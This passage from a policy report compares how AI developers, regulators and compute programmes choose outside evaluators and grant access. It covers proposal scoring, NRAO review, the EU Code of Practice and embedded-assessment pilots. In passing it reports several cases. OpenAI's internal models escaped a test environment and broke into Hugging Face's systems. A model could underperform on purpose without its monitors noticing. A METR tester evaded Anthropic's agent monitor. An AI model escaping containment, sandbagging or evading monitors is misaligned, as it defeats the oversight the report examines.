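| Weighted sum (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | A and B tie |
| Weighted sum (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 | A |
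| Weighted sum (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | B |
| Merit × relevance, feasibility at least 2 | 15 | 15 | 16 | C |
| Merit × relevance, feasibility at least 3 | 15 | 15 | Out | A and B tie |

The reviewers' scores are the same in every row, but any of the three proposals can come first, depending on the weights. A's lead over B is twice the difference between the weights for merit and safety relevance, so those two weights decide which of them ranks higher. C can at best tie for first, because its merit and relevance scores are exactly the average of A's and B's and its feasibility score is lower than both.

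C wins under the product because multiplication favours balanced scores. Two scores that add up to eight have the highest product when both are four. This suits a programme that wants research to be both good and relevant. Under the equal weights in the table, a brilliant but irrelevant proposal with scores of 5, 1 and 4 gets 3.2, the same as a middling one with 3, 3 and 4. Multiplying merit by relevance separates them, giving 5 for the first and 9 for the second.

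Multiplying scores has the drawback that the result can depend on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, a proposal with 5 for merit and 2 for relevance beats one with 3 and 3, by ten to nine. If reviewers made the same judgments on a scale from 0 to 4, the scores would be 4 and 1 against 2 and 2, and the proposals would tie. A weighted sum avoids this problem because starting the scale one point lower reduces every total by the same amount.

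Gates are simple to explain, but reviewers often give the same proposal different scores, and a gate can let a small disagreement decide the outcome. C has a feasibility score of 2, so it comes first if the minimum is 2 and gets nothing if the minimum is 3.

A pass-or-fail test makes most sense for serious risk of misuse, because scientific merit does not make a leak less harmful. Scores for merit and relevance can reasonably be either added or multiplied, provided that the developer chooses the formula and the weights before anyone opens the proposals. Otherwise reviewers could pick a favourite and then choose weights that favour it. Applicants to Anthropic's AI for Science programme can't rule this out, because its rules give no weights.

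### How NRAO reaches a ranking

None of these formulas adjusts for reviewers who use the same scale differently. One reviewer may give almost every proposal a 3, while another uses the full range. NRAO has a documented procedure for this that is a useful model for panels, although its reviewers give each proposal one overall score rather than scoring each criterion.

Scientists submit proposals to the National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO) twice a year. The observatory sorts them by field among science review panels, each with a chair and at least five other members. The scientific case in a regular proposal can be up to four pages long, compared with one page at Thinking Machines. Panel members first declare conflicts of interest, which under NRAO's *Proposal Review Process* include working in the same department as an applicant or having collaborated with one in the past five years.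 Members with a conflict cannot read the proposal.

The chair then assigns at least four reviewers to each proposal. Working separately, they write comments and give a score from 0.1 to 9.9, where a low score is good. They do not see the staff's technical assessment until they have submitted their own reviews. NRAO then adjusts each reviewer's scores so that they average 5 and have a standard deviation of 2, a measure of how widely they spread. If a reviewer's scores have mean m and standard deviation s, a score x becomes

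5 + 2(x − m)/s

Suppose a generous reviewer, whose scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, gives a proposal 2.5. A harsher colleague, whose scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, gives it 4. Both scores become 3, because each reviewer placed the proposal one standard deviation better than their own average. The method assumes that the reviewers received batches of similar quality. If one reviewer got the best proposals, the adjustment would penalise those proposals.

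Next the panel meets remotely. One reviewer leads the discussion of each proposal and drafts the joint comments. According to NRAO's *Proposal Review System*, the panel usually keeps the adjusted average but can change it by consensus. The panel then ranks its proposals, and NRAO converts each rank to 10R/N, where R is the rank and N is the number of proposals in that panel. The best of ten proposals and the fourth of 40 both receive 1.0, because both are at the edge of the top tenth. NRAO can then merge lists from panels that never read each other's proposals, again on the assumption that each field sent in work of similar quality.

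A committee of the panel chairs fits the proposals on the merged list to the available time, without reassessing their merit. It gives each proposal a priority from A, which almost guarantees an observation, to D, which may fill a gap in the schedule, or N, which means the observatory will not schedule it. The directors then check that everyone followed the procedure, and the observatory director may adjust a result. Applicants receive the panel's comments, their rank and their priority. They cannot appeal, but they can submit an improved proposal for a later round.

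A developer could copy much of this. Having reviewers score proposals independently before any discussion keeps a confident speaker from setting everyone's opinion, and it leaves a record that shows whether the meeting changed the outcome. Staff could do the technical checks while outside scientists judge merit, which would use the knowledge of both. The observatory's director makes the final decision, and a developer would want to keep that power too. But applicants can compare the final priority with the panel's rank and comments, so they can more easily notice an override.

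This kind of review would take too much work for small grants. NRAO tries to give no reviewer more than about 35 proposals. At that rate, giving 2,000 applications a month four reviews each would take about 230 reviewers. Requests for unreleased models or helpful-only versions are presumably far fewer, and the effort would be in proportion to their risk. Developers might be tempted to have their own models read the applications. NRAO forbids reviewers to upload proposals to AI services or to use AI to judge a proposal's strengths and weaknesses, though they may use it to make their own comments more readable.

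### Whose definition of safety

A developer that scores proposals for safety relevance has to define safety first, which reviewers of telescope proposals don't need to do. Its definition can easily turn into a list of the developer's own interests.

Thinking Machines illustrates the problem. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company argues that safe open-weight models are public goods and describes research on whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. Its first suggested grant topic is whether fine-tuning can make a model better at defending computers while barely improving its skill at attacking them. The next two are filters that find hazardous material in training data, and safeguards that survive later fine-tuning. All three would help a company that has already decided to publish its weights do so more safely, while a study of whether anyone should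 publish them fits the list less well.

A reviewer may mark a proposal down for safety relevance because it falls outside the company's plans, yet the score will seem to be a neutral judgment of the proposal's importance. Researchers then learn to propose what the company wants. The academics whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed already chose projects based on the access they could get.

The usual reply is that a safety programme must define its subject, because otherwise reviewers could not compare proposals and almost anyone could call their work safety research. Anthropic's wellbeing grants are narrower than Thinking Machines' programme, but the announcement states their subject, so nobody is misled. Thinking Machines also left applicants considerable room. It calls its list non-exhaustive "on purpose", and its criteria cover closed models too. One of its suggestions is to estimate the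 worst harm that an open model could do after release, so someone who wanted to show that open release is dangerous could apply under that heading.

Like the case for staff review, this reply is convincing for credits but much weaker for raw chains of thought or a helpful-only model, where the developer's definition of safety determines what any outsider can study. One remedy would be to score a proposal's importance to safety separately from its fit with the company's agenda, so that reviewers would have to record when they turned down important work for lack of fit. Another is for the developer to disclose its definition as a choice. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers take positions on what "safe" means and when to stop testing without having to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices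 visible without prescribing them.

### What the EU Code requires

A definition can also come from outside the companies, as in the European Union's Code of Practice, which developers may sign voluntarily. Its safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from developers and civil society. Signatories must assess four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The description of loss of control mentions deception, so the deception study would be relevant under the Code whatever the developer's own priorities. A study of discrimination might not be, because signatories must consider such risks but may conclude that a given one is not a "systemic risk",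 the Code's term for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is for a developer that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no suitable evaluator. That developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

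To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk and experience of testing models, have information security procedures, and agree to protect any confidential information they will see. As signs of expertise, the Code lists a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a published evaluation method that others have reviewed or widely used, or three years' relevant work. Any one is enough, so an unaffiliated researcher with a well-known test could qualify.

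The Code also requires developers to give evaluators "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must also get enough time, computing power and engineering help. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code does not state when developers must grant the deepest of these forms of access.

The provisions after release are closer to an open application programme. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. To choose these evaluators, signatories must "publish suitable criteria for assessing applications". The criteria may differ for each kind of access, so a developer can be strict about a helpful-only model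 and lenient about the public one. The requirement lapses for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer, which the developer initially decides.

Signatories also agree not to train models on the tests without permission or retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test or publish responsibly. In return, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

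The duty to publish criteria is the strongest rule on the subject, but it does not require a signatory to publish weights or a scale, answer by a certain date, give reasons for a refusal or hear an appeal. The Code also does not define "suitable" criteria or an "adequate" number of evaluators. For tests before release, the developer must explain its choice of evaluator in its report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules, but a rejected applicant may never see that explanation.

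### Compliance since August 2026

The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. They face fines of up to 3% of global turnover if they break the Act's rules. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its practices match the Code.

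It is unclear whether signatories are complying with the provisions on evaluators. The European Commission states that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it, but it does not specifically mention the duty to publish criteria. The AI Office prefers to settle doubts through technical discussions with companies and uses its formal powers when these are not enough. Such discussions may work well, but they produce little that outsiders can read.

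Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent those requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of the most advanced models. The requests are not findings, and the AI Office has not announced whether any provider has breached or complied with the evaluator provisions.

The developers' own programmes give some reason for doubt. OpenAI's and Anthropic's credit schemes cover only public models, so they leave out two of the three kinds of access that the Code lists for evaluators after release. The companies might answer that invited testers meet the requirement, or that an exemption applies. But the Code's phrase "assessing applications" implies that people can apply, and a researcher would struggle to find published criteria for access to a helpful-only Claude or GPT model.

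The regulator's small size makes early answers less likely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported continuing criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

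The AI Office is working out what makes an evaluator qualified. In July it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence from the developer's management, money and operations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports on the meeting and describes views that may still change. A public scoring system would make it harder for a developer to dismiss a capable critic as unqualified. It would not help rank research proposals, because it does not score the merit of each project.

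Embedded assessors raise similar but harder questions. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November for a workshop in January 2027, the AI Office asks whether a regulator should grade evaluators and how to credit work they cannot show because of confidentiality agreements. An assessor's best evidence of skill may be a report that only the developer has read, which favours people developers have already chosen.

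## Invited assessors and access by negotiation

Researchers get the deepest access by invitation. A developer picks an outside organisation, and the two negotiate what the outsiders will study, which systems and people they may see, and what they may publish. There is no application form or deadline for rival proposals, and nobody scores the plan against a list of criteria.

In 2026 this kind of access began to take the form of the embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving embedded assessors employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. The paper comes from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and has the same lead author as the study of access levels. It gives two main reasons for working inside the company. First, some risks depend on how a developer uses, monitors and restricts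 its own models, which nobody can judge from a copy of the model alone. Second, sharing secrets on a company laptop in a supervised room is safer than giving access through login details sent over the internet.

Other industries already have outside inspectors on site. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant. The regulator picks those inspectors and the plant has to let them in, whereas an AI developer chooses its own assessors and can decline to have any.

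### Assessments before the pledges

METR had negotiated access several times before any chief executive promised it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, with access to raw chains of thought, and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then published its own report without needing the companies to approve its conclusions. Because of these disclosure limits, the public report leaves out some supporting evidence and context, and it does not mark every omission.

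In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents working inside the company. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity appear to come from somewhere else, so the monitor missed it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. The exercise also exposed a bug that left agents launched by other agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than a day.

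In July 2026, some of OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research investigate on site. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six after OpenAI agreed to further visits. They worked through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, using AI tools that cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. However, they could not question the model involved, and about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

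These investigations found things that no one with only ordinary API access could have found. They were also small and improvised, and the developer decided each time how much the assessors could see.

### The pledges of September 2026

According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact findings merely because they were unfavourable.

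On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that the company would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for embedding evaluators.

"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, because a salesperson and a senior safety researcher are both employees but see different things. Charnock and colleagues tie the phrase to staff who carry out similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers, which gives an assessor a specific level of access to ask for. A developer would then have to explain why it withheld a file from the assessor that its own risk team could open.

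Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and the danger may lie as much in the company's procedures as in the model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was working to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports its point about timing, since the models involved did the damage during internal testing.

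### The Evaluator Forum's five conditions

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes standards for outside evaluation, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, all signing in a personal capacity. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks every frontier developer to embed evaluators and lists five conditions for doing so credibly:

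- Evaluators must be independent. They keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with one, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.
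- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact their reports only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
- Developers must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
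- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff, except where this would expose customers' or other outsiders' sensitive data.

The Forum points to its AEF-1 standard as an example of putting such conditions in writing. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for an outside evaluation, and METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters. Readers can use it to compare the conditions behind two reports. For example, a finding of "no deception" is stronger evidence if the evaluators chose their own tests than if they ran the developer's.

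Some signatories would benefit from the conditions, including the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI models, and a member of METR's policy staff. The many academics on the list have less to gain, and the conditions resemble long-established practice in financial auditing, where firms must disclose their conflicts of interest. The Forum does not ask developers to choose evaluators by open competition, so a developer could meet all five conditions with organisations it had picked privately.

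### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its pilot with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals. The pilot came with protocols for agreeing the scope, working securely on site, settling disputes, talking to employees, handling conflicts of interest and publishing results.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the arrangements in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI promised assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting commitments it had made under an agreement called the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

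The table compares the four arrangements. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | What can a model's internals reveal about problems in a training run? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways its tests missed? A second study, of monitors, is provisionally agreed | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
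| Length | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
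| Who sets priorities | Four claims set in advance; the two sides dispute the scope | Unclear | METR, within the chosen run and agreed access | Transluce, within the agreed material; OpenAI decides on anything more |
| Payment | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power; fees unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Main audience | The public | OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | The public and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
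| Publication | Two reports, with redactions | Lessons and findings as the work goes on | Unclear | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

METR has the clearest right to follow its own judgment, but only within one training run. Choosing a reinforcement learning run is sensible, because a model can learn to game its rewards during that kind of training. Even if METR found no problems, that finding would apply only to that run.

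Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, and Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal shows some independence, but the public should not count work done mainly for the developer's engineers as outside scrutiny, however useful it is to them.

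### Transluce's terms

Transluce has published the most detailed account of what an invited assessor agrees to. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated three days before OpenAI's own announcement, describes a six-week review of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of data.

Each member of the embedded team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is normal for people who will handle trade secrets, but a company could use it to keep out a known critic. It would help if OpenAI gave Transluce its reasons whenever it rejected someone.

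Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is the most valuable of the terms because each refusal will appear in a report that regulators and journalists are likely to read. None of the developers' open programmes gives outsiders anything similar.

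Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before release and may request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category is much wider than the Forum's, because nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

The other restriction forbids Transluce to publish any results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests catch deception in a released model but miss it in a stronger one that only employees use, it could publish only the first, more reassuring result. This is a serious weakness, because much of the case for embedding is that models can be dangerous while companies use them internally, before release.

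Transluce will give its complete findings, including the unpublished part, to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will take disputes over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and can also approach the committee directly if that is not enough. How much this protects the public depends on how the committee responds to an unfavorable report, and no outsider will see the full text to judge that response.

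Transluce accepts no payment, which removes the most obvious pressure to please OpenAI. Another source therefore has to pay the salaries, and smaller groups may be unable to work on such terms. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

### Apollo's terms

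Apollo's six assessors are to examine the four claims about subversion described at the start of this report and publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and the other on testing, internal use and whether anyone would detect a model's plotting.

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If it cannot get the records, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

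The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees misremember things and may talk more freely if their casual remarks will not be published. But it gives the company control over employees' testimony, one of the main things an assessor gains by being on site. The right to report a refusal only partly makes up for this, because readers cannot tell whether OpenAI declined to confirm something damning or something merely commercially awkward.

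OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It uses the term "meta-transparency" for its rights to describe the conditions and limits of its own work. It has already needed these rights and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

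### The dispute over access

Within days, on 18 November, NPR reported that AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Altman had told a conference two days earlier that outside opinions on safety work would be "increasingly important and valuable". Mowshowitz called the four organisations credible and welcomed the voluntary programme, but also concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

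According to EconoTimes, Apollo had said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. By 4 December Alex Meinke, its head of research, had publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed the full assessment to one part of one model's training. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, wrote that this access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess Apollo's claims.

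OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had mischaracterised the "initial access" OpenAI intended to give. Faisal reports that Chen was also disappointed by what looked like an attempt to influence the decision while talks continued. Asked about the complaint, the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said OpenAI had acted on safety and not just talked about it.

The two accounts may describe the same offer. OpenAI had promised "selected" models and data for a first stage, which left it wide discretion over what to share. Apollo may yet get more if this was only the initial access, as Chen says. But if it is the full scope, as Meinke says, the assessment cannot do what both sides announced. Access to one part of one model's training is relevant to only the first of Apollo's four claims, that training did not reward subversion. It cannot establish even that claim, because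 another part of training might have rewarded subversion. Checking whether models attempted subversion during internal use would require usage records, which are not part of training.

The fourth claim, that someone would notice a model reasoning about subversion, also looks harder to support than it did a year ago. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted, could underperform on purpose without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. Apollo would learn little from a single slice of training about how often that happens in practice.

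Chen's complaint about pressure shows how little leverage an invited assessor has. Apollo can accept the access on offer, walk away, or go public, but if it goes public it may not be invited again. The Forum's condition on retaliation is meant for this situation. The disagreement also matters beyond the two organisations, because OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight by arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and that the industry can host outside assessors instead. That position is weaker if the assessors get little access.

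The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge, and Apollo and Transluce, two of the four organisations in the programme, agree with them. The pilot may still lead to something better, and the best evidence for this is the plan for a second Transluce assessment.

### How Anthropic chooses its evaluators

Anthropic announced its first partner on the day the Forum published its letter. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes testing and attacking models, assessing their alignment and checking their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic says it values Accenture's understanding of how businesses use AI in practice, which is relevant to testing products but less obviously so to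 finding out whether a model is scheming.

Anthropic promised the evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including the ability to observe models during training and speak directly to staff. It acknowledged that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

Funding on this scale could build a profession that barely exists, without relying on a handful of nonprofits. But it is hard to reconcile with the Forum's first condition. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it gains when they trust the models it evaluates. Financial auditors face the same conflict and manage it through rules on consulting work, disclosure and staff who move between auditor and client. Anthropic would need similar rules before readers could give much weight to a favourable report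 from Accenture.

METR's earlier visit is better evidence in Anthropic's favor than the partnership is. Anthropic let an independent group publish findings that embarrassed it, and quickly fixed some of the flaws. But the visit happened only once, with a tentative plan to repeat it, and METR's public report describes no formal way to escalate a problem that Anthropic declined to fix.

### Seven design questions

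Charnock and colleagues break the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. The table sets their recommendations beside the terms of OpenAI's pilot.

| Question | Recommendation | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the controls and permissions that restrict them, and model alignment | Mainly alignment and monitoring |
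| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, on a par with comparable employees | From all three, but only selected items |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| When do assessments happen? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents | When OpenAI and the assessor agree |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all settled in advance | OpenAI vets Transluce's staff and rules on its further requests |
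| What becomes public? | A detailed report at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | Two reports from Apollo and one from Transluce, with wider redactions for Transluce |
| Where do serious concerns go? | To a senior safety official, then a board-level body, then in exceptional cases a government | For Transluce, to executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

The pilot comes closest on escalation and falls furthest short on duration. Companies change their internal models, tools and monitors so often that a report on December's systems may be out of date by spring. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators on site permanently, as inspectors are in nuclear plants, and treat periodic visits as a stopgap. They acknowledge that assessors who share an office with the staff for years may grow too friendly to criticise them, and that few organisations have enough qualified people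 to supply a permanent team. Rotating the assessors would help keep them independent but would require more qualified people.

A developer that decides when to invite assessors can also bias the results by inviting them when it expects good news. Readers would then see reassuring reports that are individually accurate but give a false picture overall. An exit clause, which lets a developer stop publication as long as it discloses that the assessment took place, would have the same effect. Charnock and colleagues discuss such clauses as a way to persuade reluctant companies, but recommend that developers not be able to block publication, which is the better rule.

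The paper gives strong guidance on what should happen after an evaluator arrives but, like the Forum's letter, much less on how to choose one. None of its seven questions covers that choice.

### What a merit panel would add

Today an outsider cannot tell whether another organisation had a better plan for studying subversion at OpenAI. Previous collaboration probably counts for a lot, since Apollo and METR had both already worked with OpenAI. An open call, with a panel judging proposals before the negotiation, would give a good but unknown team a chance.

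A written proposal would bring the larger benefit. Reviewers would ask Apollo what evidence it needed for each of its four claims, and Apollo would answer that the third claim requires records of internal use. If OpenAI later offered part of one training run, anyone could compare the offer with the approved plan and see which claims had become untestable. Now, outsiders have two conflicting public statements and no agreed document to check them against.

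A panel could also choose some of the subjects of assessment. If the developer picks the training run, it may pick one it believes is clean, even without intending to deceive. A panel that applied conflict-of-interest rules would also separate consultants such as Goodfire from assessors who report to the public, so that nobody confused the two kinds of work.

Reviewers could not judge everything in advance. METR's employee discovered the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring by exploring the system, and no proposal written beforehand could have described it. A panel that required a detailed method would favour teams that already knew the company's infrastructure or could convincingly pretend to. It would do better to judge the importance of the question, the team's competence and independence, and the kinds of evidence the team would need, and leave the daily choices to the assessors.

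The usual objection to panels, that they cause delay, is weaker here than for small grants. OpenAI announced its pilot 65 days after Altman's pledge, and Transluce's work was due to start about three weeks later. A panel could have read proposals while the lawyers discussed confidentiality, and might have added little delay.

Delays would matter much more once the work had begun. If a panel took one week to approve each new access request, three successive requests would use up half of Transluce's six weeks. After an accident like the one at Hugging Face, investigators need access within days, before the company changes its systems or loses its records. Proposal rounds held every six months, like those for telescopes, would be too slow.

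The panel could avoid this by approving a pool of assessors and a standard set of terms in advance. After an incident, a developer could then call in any member of the pool without delay. For planned work, the panel would compare proposals. While the work was under way, its only role would be to receive the developer's reasons for each refused request. It could review the refusals afterwards and publish a count. Charnock and colleagues already recommend that developers give evaluators a specific reason for every refusal. Under this arrangement the panel would see those reasons too, but developers would not need its approval to refuse a request.

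Finding reviewers would be harder than finding time for the reviews. The people best able to judge a plan for detecting deception tend to work for the developers or for organisations that carry out such assessments. Many of them would have to withdraw under NRAO's rule against reviewing anyone you have worked with in the past five years. University researchers could fill some of the places. So could people who have inspected banks or nuclear plants, because they know how companies behave during inspections, even if they have no experience reading a model's chain of thought.

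## Compute allocation: the NAIRR pilot and supercomputer committees

Supercomputer centres have had to find independent reviewers for much longer than AI developers have. Reviewers have judged the merit of requests for time on American public supercomputers since the mid-1980s, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding national centres. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024, uses a similar review to allocate computing time for AI research. It also allocates credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which makes it one of the few outside bodies that help decide who gets resources that AI developers control.

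Academics need the computing time because they have fallen far behind industry. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that academic laboratories built about 65% of the most computing-intensive notable models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. At a leading AI conference in 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended spending public computing on work that companies are likely to neglect, such as scrutiny of large models, and giving outsiders structured access to the companies' own systems. NAIRR provides only the shallowest form of that access.

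### Who runs and supplies the pilot

NSF leads the pilot with 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, nonprofits and foundations. According to the NAIRR Pilot's description of its governance, a programme office recruits partners and sets allocation policy, a working group runs the reviews, and the agencies that contribute resources sit on a steering committee, which has no company members.

Companies supply much of what the NAIRR pilot gives out. NSF lists $30 million of support from the chipmaker NVIDIA, most of it computing time, and $20 million in credits from Microsoft. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Anthropic pledged Claude access for ten researchers working on climate change. A company can therefore choose the research subject when it makes its pledge, before any reviewer has read a proposal. For example, Anthropic's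 pledge would not cover a study of whether Claude deceives its testers, although OpenAI's would cover the same study of its own models.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article by Granted, which sells grant-writing software. NSF kept it going and, in September, gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The money pays for coordination, a single national portal, training and user support (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Agencies and companies will continue to supply the computers and models. Neither NSF nor the San Diego centre announced new rules for choosing projects, and according to Granted, the pilot's monthly reviews are still running.

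The first round supported 35 projects in May 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. NSF's director said then that the pilot did not have the resources for 50, the news site MeriTalk reported. By September 2026, NSF counted more than 800 research projects, or just under 30 a month since the first awards. These figures leave out unsuccessful applications, so a success rate can't be calculated from them.

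### From the form to the award

If the team testing for deception applies to the pilot for credits, its members must work through an eligible organisation in the United States and apply from an institutional email address. They fill in a form and attach a description of up to three pages, covering the scientific goal, estimated resources, technical support needs, and the team's experience. According to the guidance for applicants, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), the team can apply at any time, and requests that arrive by the 15th of a month normally go into that month's review.

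At least two reviewers read each request, and larger or more complicated ones may get more. The pilot recruits some of its reviewers through a call for volunteers on its website. They judge six things:

- whether the project fits the pilot's themes
- whether it is ready to start and likely to make progress soon
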